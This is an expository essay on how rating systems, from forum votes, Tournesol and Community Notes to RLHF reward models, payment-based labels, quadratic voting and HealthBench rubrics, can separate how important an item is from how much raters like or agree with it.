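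This pattern would still not prove bias, because someone who thinks a comment is false may reasonably conclude that it contributes little. Researchers could test for bias using claims they can check independently. For example, they could compare two factual corrections that are equally accurate, clear and consequential, one supporting the forum's usual view and the other undermining it. If readers gave the unwelcome correction fewer value votes, bias would be a more plausible explanation.

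The relationship between karma and agreement also matters less for comments that don't follow it. One user wanted to search for comments with high karma and low agreement, expecting to find good arguments they had not seen before. With only one kind of vote, these comments might have had middling scores and been hard to find.

High scores can also mislead about importance. The highest-scoring comments, good and bad, mostly came from discussions of controversies that had drawn a large audience. A reader of the results noticed that the comments with the most agreement were all defences against questions or criticism, mostly of the movement's leaders, and that none concerned the movement's core work. These comments may have mattered a great deal at the time, but their scores also depended on how many people the controversy had attracted.

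### Importance as one of ten criteria

*Tournesol* (Hoang, Faucon and colleagues, 2021) describes a platform of the same name that collects judgements about which YouTube videos recommendation algorithms should promote. Contributors judge importance as a separate question. A contributor picks two videos and moves a slider towards the better one, from 0 for the video on the left to 100 for the one on the right.

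Only one criterion, "Should be largely recommended", appears by default. Contributors can also compare the videos on nine optional criteria, including "Reliable and not misleading", "Entertaining and relaxing" and "Important and actionable". To score well on the last, a video should present information with major consequences and practical plans that would have a large impact.

This criterion is close to item importance, but it combines how consequential a video's subject is with how easily viewers can act on it. A video about the risk of a supervolcano might have a subject with major consequences but give viewers nothing to do. A video on washing hands before cooking is easy to act on. Contributors may weigh the two qualities differently, especially since Hoang and colleagues expect most of them to rely on a criterion's name without reading its full description.

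Tournesol also lets people looking for videos set sliders for how much each criterion matters to them, and it ranks videos by the weighted sum of their scores. Moving the sliders can put an entertaining video above an important one, but it does not change either video's score for importance.

Hoang and colleagues report that most correlations between the ten criteria were weak in the early data, which suggests that contributors did not simply repeat one general impression ten times. However, importance was "quite correlated" with encouraging better habits, perhaps because a video that persuades people to stop smoking scores well on both. Reliability, clarity and safety from misunderstanding also tended to correlate with one another. Hoang and colleagues don't specifically discuss the correlation between importance and the overall recommendation, so their discussion doesn't show how closely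 contributors' recommendations followed what they considered important.

The correlations were lower among the top 10% of videos. Hoang and colleagues had expected this because of Berkson's paradox, a statistical effect of selecting items by their overall quality. If a video can reach the top group by being either very important or very entertaining, the unimportant videos in that group will mostly be entertaining. Importance and entertainment can then appear negatively correlated among the top videos even if they are unrelated across all videos.

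The same effect may have weakened the correlations in the full dataset, since contributors mostly rated videos they already thought worth recommending. A few people also supplied most of the ratings. An AI company that collected importance ratings only on its best answers could, for the same reason, underestimate how closely importance and liking are related.

More than 50 videos were Pareto-optimal, meaning no other video beat them on all ten criteria. Hoang and colleagues take this as a reason to let users choose their own weights. The result is weaker evidence that the criteria measure different things, because ten scores with a lot of random error would also produce many such videos.

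Tournesol's early scoring method discarded some of what contributors reported. It treated each criterion separately and used a version of the Bradley-Terry model to convert comparisons into scores. Leaving the slider exactly in the middle had the same effect as not answering, although the contributor may have meant that the videos were equally important. An updated version of *Solidago* (2022) describes the replacement method, which the site has used since September 2023.

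Hoang and colleagues also thought that a weighted sum might be the wrong way to combine the criteria. In their view, a reasonably reliable video is far better than a misleading one, but an extremely reliable video is not far better than a reasonably reliable one. They proposed to test different ways of combining the optional criteria against people's overall recommendations. This would show the revealed weight of importance, meaning how much it contributes to a recommendation, but not whether contributors gave it as much weight as it deserves.

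### From agreement to helpfulness on Community Notes

In Twitter's Birdwatch programme, now X's Community Notes, contributors wrote notes that added context to potentially misleading tweets, and other contributors rated the notes. Raters once answered separate questions about agreement and helpfulness.

Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note Rating* (2021) contains a rating from 30 June 2021 by someone who disagreed with a note and marked it as not helpful. In another of the archive's records, from two weeks earlier, a person agreed with a note and found it helpful. The form had changed by 11 June 2022. In the archive's *Birdwatch Note Rating* (2022), a contributor called a note "somewhat helpful" and recorded no view on agreement.

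The change log in Birdwatch's *Download Data* confirms that Twitter removed the agreement question and replaced a yes-or-no question about helpfulness with a choice of yes, somewhat or no. The log gives no reason for either change. Twitter may have wanted a shorter form or found that the two answers usually matched, but a pair of ratings from the archive can't show how often they did. Twitter published the ratings data, so researchers could compare agreement with helpfulness for the period when contributors answered both questions.

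Ratings still reflected agreement after the question was removed. Contributors tended to rate notes by people on their own political side as helpful and to label posts by the other side as misleading. Twitter later adopted a bridging algorithm to reduce this effect. The algorithm uses contributors' past ratings to place them along a spectrum of opinion, and treats a note as helpful only if enough people with opposing views rate it as helpful.

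In a simplified example, 150 contributors lean one way and 50 lean the other. One note gets positive ratings from 90% of the larger group and 10% of the smaller one, for a total of 140 out of 200. Another gets positive ratings from 60% of each group, for a total of 120. The partisan note ranks higher by a simple count, but the other ranks higher under a rule that requires support from both groups.

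Bridging therefore deals with conflation after people have voted. The form collects one judgement, and the algorithm uses differences between voters to reduce the influence of shared political loyalties. This could explain why a platform might no longer need to ask directly about agreement, although there is no evidence that this was Twitter's reason. According to Meta's *Community Notes*, the company similarly looks for agreement on a note's helpfulness among contributors who normally disagree.

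But the bridging rule measures agreement across political divides, which can differ from importance. People on both sides may readily accept a note that a photograph of a cat is three years old, while a note correcting a dangerous claim about a vaccine might never gain enough support from people who believe the claim. The rule protects readers from partisan notes, but it may also withhold some notes they badly need.

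The rating form still records importance in a small way. Contributors can select reasons for their rating, and Twitter added one for notes that provide important context. It also removed the reason "informative", which could apply equally to a trivial or a crucial detail. Another new reason, for notes that are not needed, separates importance from agreement particularly well. For example, a contributor can agree with everything in a note explaining that an obvious joke is not literally true and still mark the note as unnecessary.

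The reasons contributors could choose depended on their overall rating. Twitter let those who rated a note "somewhat helpful" choose both positive and negative reasons. Someone who thought a note contained vital context but had poor sources could choose that middle rating and record both views in the reasons, which the rating alone would not show.

Twitter also reported that, in three surveys, people who saw a Birdwatch note were on average 20–40% less likely to agree with the substance of a potentially misleading tweet. This is better evidence that notes affect what readers believe than more approving votes would be. The importance of the effect would still depend on what the tweet claimed and what people might have done if they had believed it.

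### Engagement and what people want to see

Large social networks mostly rank posts by predicting what users will do. In April 2023, Twitter's algorithm used ten kinds of engagement, including reposting a tweet, replying to it and lingering on it for at least two minutes. These actions show that a tweet received attention, but not whether it deserved attention. A person may reply to an insult because it made them angry, or spend two minutes trying to understand a badly written joke.

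In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared this ranking with what users said they wanted. Over two weeks in February 2023, they studied 806 Twitter users in the United States. For each person, they collected the first ten tweets the engagement algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed.

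Participants then answered questions about the tweets in random order. They said how each one made them feel, whether it was political and whether they wanted to see tweets like it when they used Twitter. They answered the last question with "Yes", "Indifferent" or "No", which the researchers scored as 1, 0 and −1.

The next table shows how the tweets chosen by the algorithm differed from the most recent ones. The unit is the standard deviation of the answers about the most recent tweets.

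| Participants' judgement | Difference (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| **Wanted to see tweets like this, all tweets** | +0.06 |
| **Wanted to see tweets like this, political tweets only** | −0.18 |
| **The author was expressing anger** | +0.47 |
| **The author was hostile to the other political side** | +0.24 |
| **The tweet made the reader angry** | +0.27 |

People only slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall, and they liked its political choices less than the recent political tweets. Yet Twitter's internal experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. Time spent and stated preference can therefore move in opposite directions for political content, so a developer who optimises one may worsen the other.

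The study had several limitations. Participants were crowdworkers who installed a browser extension, and they were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey. They judged about 20 tweets in a row, which could have been tiring, and had to consider each one, whereas someone scrolling normally can ignore most tweets. The researchers examined participants' feeds at only one point in time.

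Milli and colleagues next simulated a feed based on people's answers. They selected the ten tweets each person most wanted to see more of from the roughly 20 that person had judged, breaking ties at random. This feed contained less anger and less partisan content than the one chosen by the engagement algorithm. But the improvement came almost entirely from removing tweets by the other political side and tweets hostile to the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same.

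These results support asking people what they want instead of inferring it from their behaviour, but saying what they want is still a form of endorsement. If an opposing politician tweets to explain a plan to close the local hospital, a reader may not want more tweets like it. The tweet could still deserve their attention, particularly if they are due to have an operation there, but a feed based on stated preferences could leave it out.

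The researchers also tested a feed that used a second judgement to break ties. When tweets tied on stated preference, the feed gave priority to those without hostility towards the other side. This greatly reduced hostile content without increasing people's exposure to tweets from their own side. Breaking ties could have this effect because the scale had only three possible answers, so ties were common. A platform could use importance in the same way, choosing the more important of two posts that a user wants equally. But this would not help the tweet about the hospital if the user had answered "No".

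A platform could instead survey people about whether a post was informative or worth their time. Both questions are closer to importance than asking whether someone liked it, but neither measures importance exactly. A post can be informative about something trivial, such as a celebrity's shoes. A good joke can be worth the few seconds it takes to read, so "worth your time" could partly measure enjoyment and length. Asking whether people needed to know something would come closer to item importance.

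Survey answers also cover only the people who respond and the posts they have seen. Milli and colleagues note that platforms rarely have stated preferences for individual items, whether from surveys or controls such as a "Do not recommend" button, so engagement remains the main target for ranking. If a platform asks about a small sample of posts and trains a model to predict the answers for the rest, the wording of the survey will affect the whole feed. For example, if the survey asks whether posts are worth people's time, the predictions would reflect their taste for jokes as well as their need for warnings.

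## Asking how much better one answer is

A rater who picks the better of two answers can also say how much better it is. Developers have asked for this in several ways, including grades such as "slightly better" and amounts of money. This records the size of a preference as well as its direction, but a large preference may mean either that the better answer is far superior or that the matter is serious.

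### Slightly better or much better

Meta used graded choices to train Llama 2, which it released in 2023. As *Llama 2* (2023) explains, raters said whether the better answer was significantly better, better, slightly better or negligibly better. (The last grade also covered being unsure.) Meta converted each grade into a margin and subtracted it from the gap between the two scores in the usual loss:

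loss = −ln [1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*(chosen) − *r*(rejected) − margin)))]

The margin trains the reward model to score the two answers further apart when the rater's preference is stronger. In the table, the chosen answer already scores 1 point higher than the rejected one, and the margins are the larger of two sets that Meta tried.

| Grade | Margin | Loss | Push towards a wider gap |
|---|---|---|---|
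| **Negligibly better or unsure** | 0 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| **Slightly better** | 1 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| **Better** | 2 | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| **Significantly better** | 3 | 2.13 | 0.88 |

Margins improved accuracy only slightly. Meta's helpfulness reward model agreed with raters on 62.5% of test pairs without margins, 62.9% with large margins, and 63.0% with margins a third of that size. Large margins helped most with pairs that raters had graded "significantly better", where accuracy rose from 79.1% to 80.7%, but slightly reduced accuracy on the closest pairs. They also pushed scores towards the extremes, which Meta thought could cause problems later because reinforcement learning can be sensitive to such shifts.

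Meta dropped the margin for its next generation of models because, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), it helped less as the amount of data grew. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, says the most common practice is to discard the grades and keep only the chosen and rejected answers.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) made better use of the grades with a different formula. Three to five raters judged each pair of answers. They first scored each answer separately on several qualities, then chose one as slightly better, better or much better than the other. They could not declare a tie, but they could reject both answers as invalid.

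Raters often disagreed about the grade. Their raw agreement was 0.489 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The researchers averaged the three most similar grades for each pair, then removed pairs where even those three were far apart or where the average rounded to zero. Agreement among the remaining 7,118 pairs was 0.878. Some of that increase is automatic, since the researchers removed the pairs people disagreed about.

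Wang and colleagues compared three losses for training a reward model on this data. The regular loss ignores the grade, and the margin loss is Meta's. The scaled loss multiplies the regular loss by 1, 2 or 3 depending on the grade, which is like showing the reward model a "much better" pair three times. The table gives each loss's score out of 100 on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model gives the better of two answers a higher score.

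| Loss | Trained from scratch | Trained first on helpfulness ratings |
|---|---|---|
| **Regular** | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| **Margin** | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| **Scaled** | 92.7 | 93.7 |

The scaled loss did best in both cases. The benefit was harder to see when Wang and colleagues used DPO to train an assistant directly on the same data. The three versions scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9 on Arena-Hard, a test of answers to difficult prompts, and each score was uncertain by nearly 3 points either way.

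*HelpSteer2-Preference* includes the raters' guidelines, which define the grades by the gap in quality between two answers. One answer is "much better" if it is correct and the other is not, or if there are major differences in readability and formatting. A rater who follows these rules would give that grade when one answer names the right capital of Australia and the other names the wrong city, and also when one answer gives the correct daily limit of paracetamol and the other gives a fatal dose. The scaled loss would triple the weight of both pairs, so the grades would not help the developer prioritize preventing the overdose.

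The grades closely followed the difference between the two answers' helpfulness ratings, with a correlation of 0.90. But they added some detail, since raters still had a consistent preference in 45.5% of the cases where both answers had the same helpfulness rating.

### Signs of strength that raters leave behind

Grades take extra effort, so Kaufmann and colleagues looked for signs of how strong a preference is in information that developers may already have. Their method, ResponseRank, published in December 2025, can use how quickly a rater chose or how many raters agreed, as well as any grades. People tend to choose faster when they have a strong preference. But some people read faster than others, and long answers take more time, so a ten-second choice could be quick for one rater and slow for another.

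ResponseRank deals with this by comparing the signal only within groups where it should mean roughly the same thing:

1. The developer groups the comparisons, for example by rater.
2. Within each group, the developer ranks them from the strongest apparent preference to the weakest, such as from the fastest choice to the slowest.
3. The developer adds a dummy item with a fixed score of zero to the bottom of the ranking.
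4. Training adjusts the reward model so that the gaps between chosen and rejected answers follow the ranking. Every gap should come above the dummy item, so every chosen answer should score higher than its rival.

Suppose a rater takes two seconds to reject a reply that ignores the question, and nine seconds to choose between two polite greetings. If the gaps in score are *g*₁ for the fast choice and *g*₂ for the slow one, the model gives this ranking a probability of:

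[exp(*g*₁) / (exp(*g*₁) + exp(*g*₂) + 1)] × [exp(*g*₂) / (exp(*g*₂) + 1)]

With gaps of 2 for the fast choice and 1 for the slow one, the probability is 49% and the loss is 0.72. If the gaps are swapped, the probability falls to 22% and the loss rises to 1.53. The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss would total 0.44 in both cases, because it does not use the timing. A comparison that is alone in its group has the ordinary loss, so developers can mix data with and without signs of strength.

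Kaufmann and colleagues tested the method on MultiPref, a dataset in which four people judged each pair of answers. When they ranked pairs by how much the four people agreed, the reward model scored 3.0 percentage points higher on RewardBench 2 than it did with ordinary training. The method also matched ordinary training with about 30% fewer pairs. This saves money only if the developer already planned to pay several people to judge each pair.

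The other two signals did worse. Grades of "slight" or "clear" raised the score by 0.6 points, which could easily be chance. Response time did not help, possibly because the raters had also answered other questions about each pair, which lengthened the recorded times. It worked better in simulations, where ResponseRank matched ordinary training with 61–83% of the data.

How quickly raters choose an answer, like how much they agree, is a doubtful sign of how much the choice matters. Raters may spot a misspelling within seconds but need several minutes to work out which of two doses is safe.

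### How much a rater would pay

Whitfill and Slocum asked raters to rank two answers, then type the most they would be willing to pay to get the better one instead of the worse one.

The researchers chose money because its units have a consistent meaning. Five dollars is worth five times as much as one dollar, but a rating of 5 out of 5 doesn't mean an answer is five times as good as one rated 1. Instead of using money, raters sometimes valued everything relative to one reference improvement, which had a value of 1. The dataset includes both kinds of judgement.

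The dataset contains more than 25,000 judgements from five people, who were undergraduates and freelancers with experience rating AI answers. The conversations came from Chatbot Arena and a dataset from Anthropic. Only one person judged each pair in the training data. In a small separate check, the raters agreed about 67% of the time. They estimated that naming an amount added roughly 6 to 10% to the time each pair took, though Whitfill and Slocum describe this figure as anecdotal.

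The reward model then learns to match the amounts:

loss = (*r*(chosen) − *r*(rejected) − payment)²

Suppose a rater would pay 5 to replace the answer that gives the paracetamol limit as 40 grams, and 0.10 to replace the one that misspells "accommodation". If the current gap in scores is 1 for both pairs, the ordinary loss is 0.31 for each. The squared-error loss is (1 − 5)² = 16 for the paracetamol pair and (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81 for the spelling pair. Training on the squared-error loss widens the first gap to 5 and narrows the second to 0.1.

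If the original model gave the good and bad answers equally often, the standard training formula would then make the assistant give the overdose less than 1% of the time and the misspelling about 48% of the time. If people only chose the better answer, without saying how much better it was, the two mistakes could be equally common.

Whitfill and Slocum also prove that this method always finds the developer's preferred model if the payments measure value accurately and cover every prompt and every pair of answers, whereas no method based on choices alone always finds it. Real payments are incomplete and inaccurate, so experiments have to show whether they help.

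### Results of training on payments

Whitfill and Slocum first checked whether payments contained anything a model could learn. They trained one model on payments and another on choices, then compared both models' scores with payments held back from training. The average squared error was 55.92% lower for the model trained on payments. That model had an advantage, because it was trained to minimise this error, while the other model's training data included no amounts. But if the payments had been random, training on them should not have helped.

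In another experiment, raters compared whole models, using pairs that differed on only three prompts to keep the task manageable. Training on payments favoured the rater's preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for training on choices. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, payments led to an acceptable model 92% of the time, compared with 33% for choices. These figures add up to more than 100% because either model was acceptable when the rater had no preference. The researchers had piloted several versions of this experiment and expanded one that looked promising, so the result may overstate the benefit.

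Whitfill and Slocum then trained a small language model on the full dataset, once with ordinary DPO and once with a version that uses payments. The first five rows of the table show how often each method favoured the answer the rater had preferred.

| Measure | Choices | Payments |
|---|---|---|
| **All pairs, counted equally** | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| **Pairs weighted by payment** | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| **Pairs weighted by importance, as judged by an AI model** | 46.0% | 49.0% |
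| **Pairs that differed in substance** | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| **Pairs that differed in style** | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| **Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard** | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Training on payments hardly changed how many pairs the model got right, but it changed which ones. The model did better on pairs that raters would pay more for and worse on matters of style, as one would expect if this training gave priority to larger improvements.

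The model's win rate on Arena-Hard rose by about 55% in relative terms, but only to about one contest in seventeen. Whitfill and Slocum give no margins of error for the results in this table. The benefit also varied widely with a setting that limits how far training can move the model from its starting point. For pairs weighted by payment, the benefit ranged from about 4 to 28 percentage points across three values of that setting. Scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning hardly changed.

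Whitfill and Slocum also ran a simulation in which an existing reward model supplied exact differences in value between answers. Training on those differences produced an average reward 50% higher than training on choices, and it did better after 2,000 steps than training on choices did after 14,000. They suggested that collecting payments could therefore be worthwhile even if developers could collect only a tenth as many payments as choices. That estimate assumes labels far more accurate than most people could give.

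### What a payment of 5 means

Whitfill and Slocum illustrate their data with two pairs of answers. Raters valued the better answer's advantage at 6.34 in the first pair and 0.13 in the second. In the first, a user asked about common data structures in computing. The better answer explained several, while the worse one was only "#NAME?", a spreadsheet error. In the second, both answers explained what a nuclear family is, but one was more formal and informative. The researchers consider the first case much more important. But the first user needed only to ask again, so the payment seems to reflect how useless the worse answer was.

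This can happen in a simple model where a rater's payment equals the improvement in quality multiplied by how much each point of quality is worth to them. One user wants a funny verse for a birthday card, and only one answer contains a verse. Another asks for the daily limit for paracetamol. Both answers give it correctly, but only one adds that many cold remedies also contain the drug.

| | Birthday verse | Paracetamol |
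|---|---|---|
| **Improvement in quality (0–10)** | 10 | 1 |
| **Value of each point** | 0.50 | 5.00 |
| **Payment** | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| **Seriousness of relying on the worse answer (0–10)** | 0 | 9 |

The payments are equal, so training would give both improvements the same priority. That may be reasonable if the payments reflect each improvement's total value. But a developer who saw only the payments could not separate how much the rater liked an answer from what was at stake, so they could not tell that one user risked a disappointing card and the other risked liver damage.

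A second question would separate them: "If the user relied on the worse answer, how serious could the consequences be?" The last row of the table gives plausible replies. Raters should also be asked this about the answer they prefer, because it may be the more dangerous one. Someone might pay 5 to get an answer that praises their business plan instead of one that predicts a loss, even though they could lose their savings by relying on the praise.

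Whoever answers the second question also needs to understand the consequences, so a pharmacist could do that while ordinary users say which answer they like.

Whitfill and Slocum measured importance by asking Claude 3.7 Sonnet to rate, from 1 to 10, how important the *difference in quality* between two answers was. The instructions defined 10 as "very significant and crucial" but did not ask what would happen to the user, so the birthday verse could score higher than the paracetamol warning.

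### Imaginary money and unequal raters

Raters don't actually pay the amounts they name, so they might exaggerate. Whitfill and Slocum respond that research in experimental economics often finds no major difference between hypothetical and real payments. A rater who doubled every amount would also do no harm, because multiplying all the values by the same number does not change which model is best. But if raters doubled only their amounts for medical advice, because that sounded responsible, medical answers would get too much weight.

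The raters also hadn't asked the questions themselves, so they were putting a price on someone else's benefit. Whitfill and Slocum paid them by the hour and gave them bonuses for agreeing with one another. The bonuses may have encouraged careful work, but they also gave raters a reason to name the amount they thought others would name.

Wealth is another difficulty, since five dollars matters less to a rich rater than to a poor one. Whitfill and Slocum address this by dividing each rater's amounts by that rater's standard deviation. If one person offers $50 and $10 for two improvements and another offers $5 and $1, both people's amounts become 2.5 and 0.5.

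Rescaling the payments is the right correction if the first person is simply ten times richer. But they might instead care ten times as much, perhaps because they depend on the assistant for information about an illness. Rescaling would then remove the difference in how much the two people care. The original amounts cannot show which explanation is true.

This matters less for Whitfill and Slocum, who aim to learn one developer's preferences. When paid raters all stand in for the developer, they differ mostly in how they use the scale. But if a company collects payments from its own users, rescaling could hide how much more the Pell Grant matters to low-income students than to others.

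Rescaling can also hide differences in importance if raters see different kinds of questions. A rater who judges mostly medical conversations may offer amounts from 1 to 100, while one who judges mostly limericks offers from 0.01 to 1. Dividing each rater's amounts by their standard deviation would make a serious medical correction look about as important as a better rhyme. Developers can reduce this risk by assigning conversations to raters at random.

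### Fixed budgets and quadratic voting

Giving everyone the same number of points keeps differences in wealth from affecting the answers. It also stops people from calling everything extremely important, as participants in life satisfaction surveys tend to do. Suppose a rater thinks four corrections are worth 5, 3, 1 and 1. The table shows how the rater might report this with 100 ordinary points or with 36 credits under quadratic voting, where *n* votes cost *n*² credits.

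| Correction | Worth to the rater | Points | Quadratic votes | Cost in credits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A wrong dose** | 5 | 50 | 5 | 25 |
| **A wrong train time** | 3 | 30 | 3 | 9 |
| **A misspelled word** | 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| **A clumsy sentence** | 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 |

Asking people to divide points among issues is a simple method that can separate importance from endorsement. In *Storable Votes and Quadratic Voting*, Casella and Sanchez (2019) asked 647 people how they would vote on each of four California propositions, then asked them to divide 100 points according to how important the issues were to them. Examples in the instructions made clear that importance did not depend on being for or against a proposition. Someone could therefore give 70 points to a measure they opposed, or none to one they supported.

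Giving both judgements takes more effort. In an experiment reported in *Iterative Local Voting for Collective Decision-making in Continuous Spaces* (2017), people who stated both their ideal outcome and a weight for each item took longer, on average, than others took to complete two rounds of a more restricted form of voting. They had spent less time reading the instructions, so the researchers suggest the difficulty lay in expressing the judgements rather than in understanding the task.

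Raters can also use ordinary points strategically. If points determine what a developer fixes, each point has the same effect wherever it goes, so a rater who cares most about the wrong dose has a reason to put all 100 there. Quadratic voting discourages this by requiring more credits for each extra vote on the same item. The first vote takes 1 credit, the second 3 and the third 5. Raters do best if they buy votes for an item until the next vote would take more credits than it is worth to them, so someone who cares twice as much about one item as another should buy about twice as many votes for it.

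Crowd Dynamics Lab (2022), a research group that has designed surveys of this kind, argues that adding more steps to an ordinary rating scale would not reveal such trade-offs accurately. A ranking would not show how strong each preference is. RadicalxChange's *Quadratic Voting*, which advocates the method, emphasises that everyone has an equal amount of "voice", so people who use many of their credits on one issue have less influence on other issues. But an equal budget also hides differences in how much people care overall, because someone with a lot at stake in all four corrections has no more credits than someone who barely cares about any of them.

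The best evidence for these methods comes from a randomised comparison. Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten (2024), in *Who cares?*, gave people in the United States one of three surveys about political issues. The first asked how much they agreed with statements. The second also asked how important each issue was to them personally. The third gave them a fixed budget to buy votes for or against each position at quadratic prices. Both the importance questions and the quadratic votes were better than agreement ratings alone at identifying people who cared enough to act on their opinions.

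A developer might therefore get useful information from a plain question about importance, without having to explain quadratic prices. The question also records importance separately from opinion. Quadratic votes combine the direction of an opinion with its strength, so someone who casts zero votes could be undecided about a vital issue or have a firm view on a trivial one.

People have also used quadratic voting to decide how an AI model should behave. In *Aligning AI with Public Values* (2024), participants chose between options for a model that analyses political videos, such as giving more specific facts or adding a way for users to give feedback. Their average satisfaction with quadratic voting was 3.89 or 4.17 out of 5, depending on how the researchers distributed voting power, compared with 3.96 and 3.93 for ranked voting. Participants evidently found both methods acceptable, but these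 ratings do not show whether the votes measured importance accurately.

The order of the questions may affect how important each one seems. *Concave Rationalization with an Ideal Point* (2024) uses a survey with prices to estimate a person's ideal answer to each of two questions and how they divide importance between the questions, as shares that add up to 1. Asking a question first raised its share by about 0.08 but had only a weak effect on the ideal answers. A developer who used a budget would need to randomize the order of the conversations, or the first one might seem more important than it was.

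Budgets cause another problem when raters work in batches. If one batch contains four medical conversations and another contains four jokes, raters will assign the same total to each. Including the same reference pair in every batch would help, because the developer could express every other improvement as a multiple of the improvement in that pair. Whitfill and Slocum did something similar when they gave a reference improvement a value of 1. Their raters had no fixed budget, though, and the researchers leave that design to future work.

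### Choosing the most and least important

In best-worst scaling, raters see a small set of items, usually four or five, and pick the most and least important instead of assigning numbers. With the four corrections in the table, a rater might choose the wrong dose as most important and the clumsy sentence as least important. Those two picks determine five of the six pairwise comparisons, leaving only the order of the train time and the misspelled word unknown. Raters repeat this with overlapping sets. Each item's score is the number of times they picked it as most important minus the number of times they picked it as least important, divided by the number of times it appeared.

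Research on values gives some support to this kind of forced choice. *HelpSteer2-Preference* cites two studies. McCarty and Shrum (2000) found that ranking options produced more differentiated answers than rating them, with fewer extreme scores. Alwin and Krosnick (1985) found that rankings and ratings described people's overall preferences about equally well but captured different aspects of them. These studies compared ratings with rankings in general, so they are only indirect evidence for best-worst scaling.

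A developer could show raters four conversations, each with a better and a worse answer, and ask in which one it mattered most that the user got the better answer. Raters would then compare an error such as a wrong dose with one such as a misspelling, which they never do when they judge one prompt at a time. They would also judge the stakes without having to say how much they liked any of the answers. However, they would have to choose one conversation from every set, even if all four were trivial. Overlapping sets can put trivial and serious conversations on the same scale, but only if some of the sets contain both.

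## Scoring qualities separately and stating their weights

Grades and payments give the developer one number for each pair of answers. Another design records a score for each quality and keeps the weights separate. Suppose a woman asks an assistant what it means that her father has type 2 diabetes. Raters score two answers from 0 to 1 on three qualities. The developer then combines the scores using one set of weights for a clinic's reference tool and another for a family support line.

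| | Accuracy | Warmth | Brevity | Score for the clinic | Score for the support line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Weights for the clinic** | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.15 | – | – |
| **Weights for the support line** | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 | – | – |
| **Answer A** | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| **Answer B** | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.78 |

Answer A's total falls from 0.83 to 0.57 under the second set of weights, although its ratings are the same. If the support line's managers later decide that accuracy should count for more, the developer only has to recalculate the totals. The developer couldn't do this with an overall rating, because it includes the rater's weights. But somebody still has to supply the weights, or a model has to learn them.

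### Weights learned from overall choices

HelpSteer, a dataset for training reward models, contains separate scores from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Its successor HelpSteer2, the source of the graded choices in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, also has separate scores. A reward model can learn to predict each score, but reinforcement learning needs a single number.

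Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, built a reward model called ArmoRM with two parts. One part predicts 19 quality scores, which it learned from eight datasets. People supplied the scores in the HelpSteer dataset, but GPT-4 supplied those in another large dataset. The other part, a gating network, reads the prompt and gives each quality a weight. The weights cannot be negative and add up to 1. Safety, for example, should count for a lot when a prompt invites a dangerous answer and for little when a pupil wants help with algebra.

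Nobody tells the gating network which weights are right. It learns them from ten datasets of overall choices, using the Bradley-Terry model, while the part that predicts the quality scores stays fixed. Any conflation in those choices can therefore return through the weights. Here is a simplified example with two qualities:

1. A user who takes warfarin asks about ibuprofen. Answer A warns about bleeding and scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.3 for warmth. Answer B is reassuring and scores 0.5 and 0.8.
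2. The gating network starts with a weight of 0.7 on accuracy and 0.3 on warmth, so A scores 0.72 and B scores 0.59.
3. ArmoRM multiplies the gap by a scaling number before it predicts a choice. If that number is 10, it predicts that 79% of raters will pick A.
4. Only 40% do. Some of the others enjoyed B more, and some didn't know that the two drugs interact.
5. Training lowers the weight on accuracy until the prediction matches the choices. This happens at about 0.51, where B scores 0.65 and A scores 0.61.

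The quality scores were all correct, but the reward model now scores the dangerous answer higher. A weight of 0.51 would accurately describe raters who cared almost equally about accuracy and warmth, but not raters who cared mainly about accuracy and missed the mistake. The raters' choices don't show which kind they were. The gating network also generalizes to similar prompts, so the error affects those too.

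ArmoRM at least makes the weights visible. A developer who sees a weight of 0.51 on accuracy for a question about medicines can override it, whereas an ordinary reward model has no such weight to inspect. The researchers made one correction of this kind themselves. Most of the quality scores rose with verbosity, so any mix of them would have rewarded length. They subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each of the others, choosing the multiple so that the adjusted score no longer correlated with verbosity in a reference dataset. This may overcorrect where longer answers are more helpful.

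ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model of the same size and 89.3 for a much larger model trained on HelpSteer2. RewardBench tests only choices between answers, so it does not measure whether ArmoRM's weights match what people consider important. The weights add up to 1 for every prompt, and the scaling number is the same for all prompts, so the gating network can shift priority from warmth to accuracy but cannot directly mark one prompt as more serious than another.

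### Points set by experts

Experts can state the weights directly in a rubric. OpenAI's HealthBench, a test of how well AI models handle health questions, contains 5,000 conversations, and physicians wrote a separate rubric for each. Every criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. An answer's score is the total points for the criteria it meets, divided by the sum of the rubric's positive points.

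Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, used the benchmark to test their own company's medical assistant. One conversation concerns a clinician's patient with haemophilia, who is bleeding into a joint and whose blood pressure keeps falling despite treatment. The table shows how the assistant's answer scored.

| Criterion | Points | Met? | Points earned |
|---|---|---|---|
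| **Tells the user to call for help within the first two sentences** | +10 | No | 0 |
| **Fails to direct the user to emergency help** | −10 | Yes | −10 |
| **Mentions giving fluids** | +7 | Yes | +7 |
| **Gives a specific dose of clotting factor** | +8 | No | 0 |

The answer scores −3 out of 25, or −0.12. If it had opened by telling the clinician to call for help, it would have scored 17, or 0.68.

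Physicians write each rubric for one conversation, so the points can also come close to recording how important each item is. A rubric for the warfarin question could give the bleeding warning 10 points, even though the user might give it a thumbs-down.

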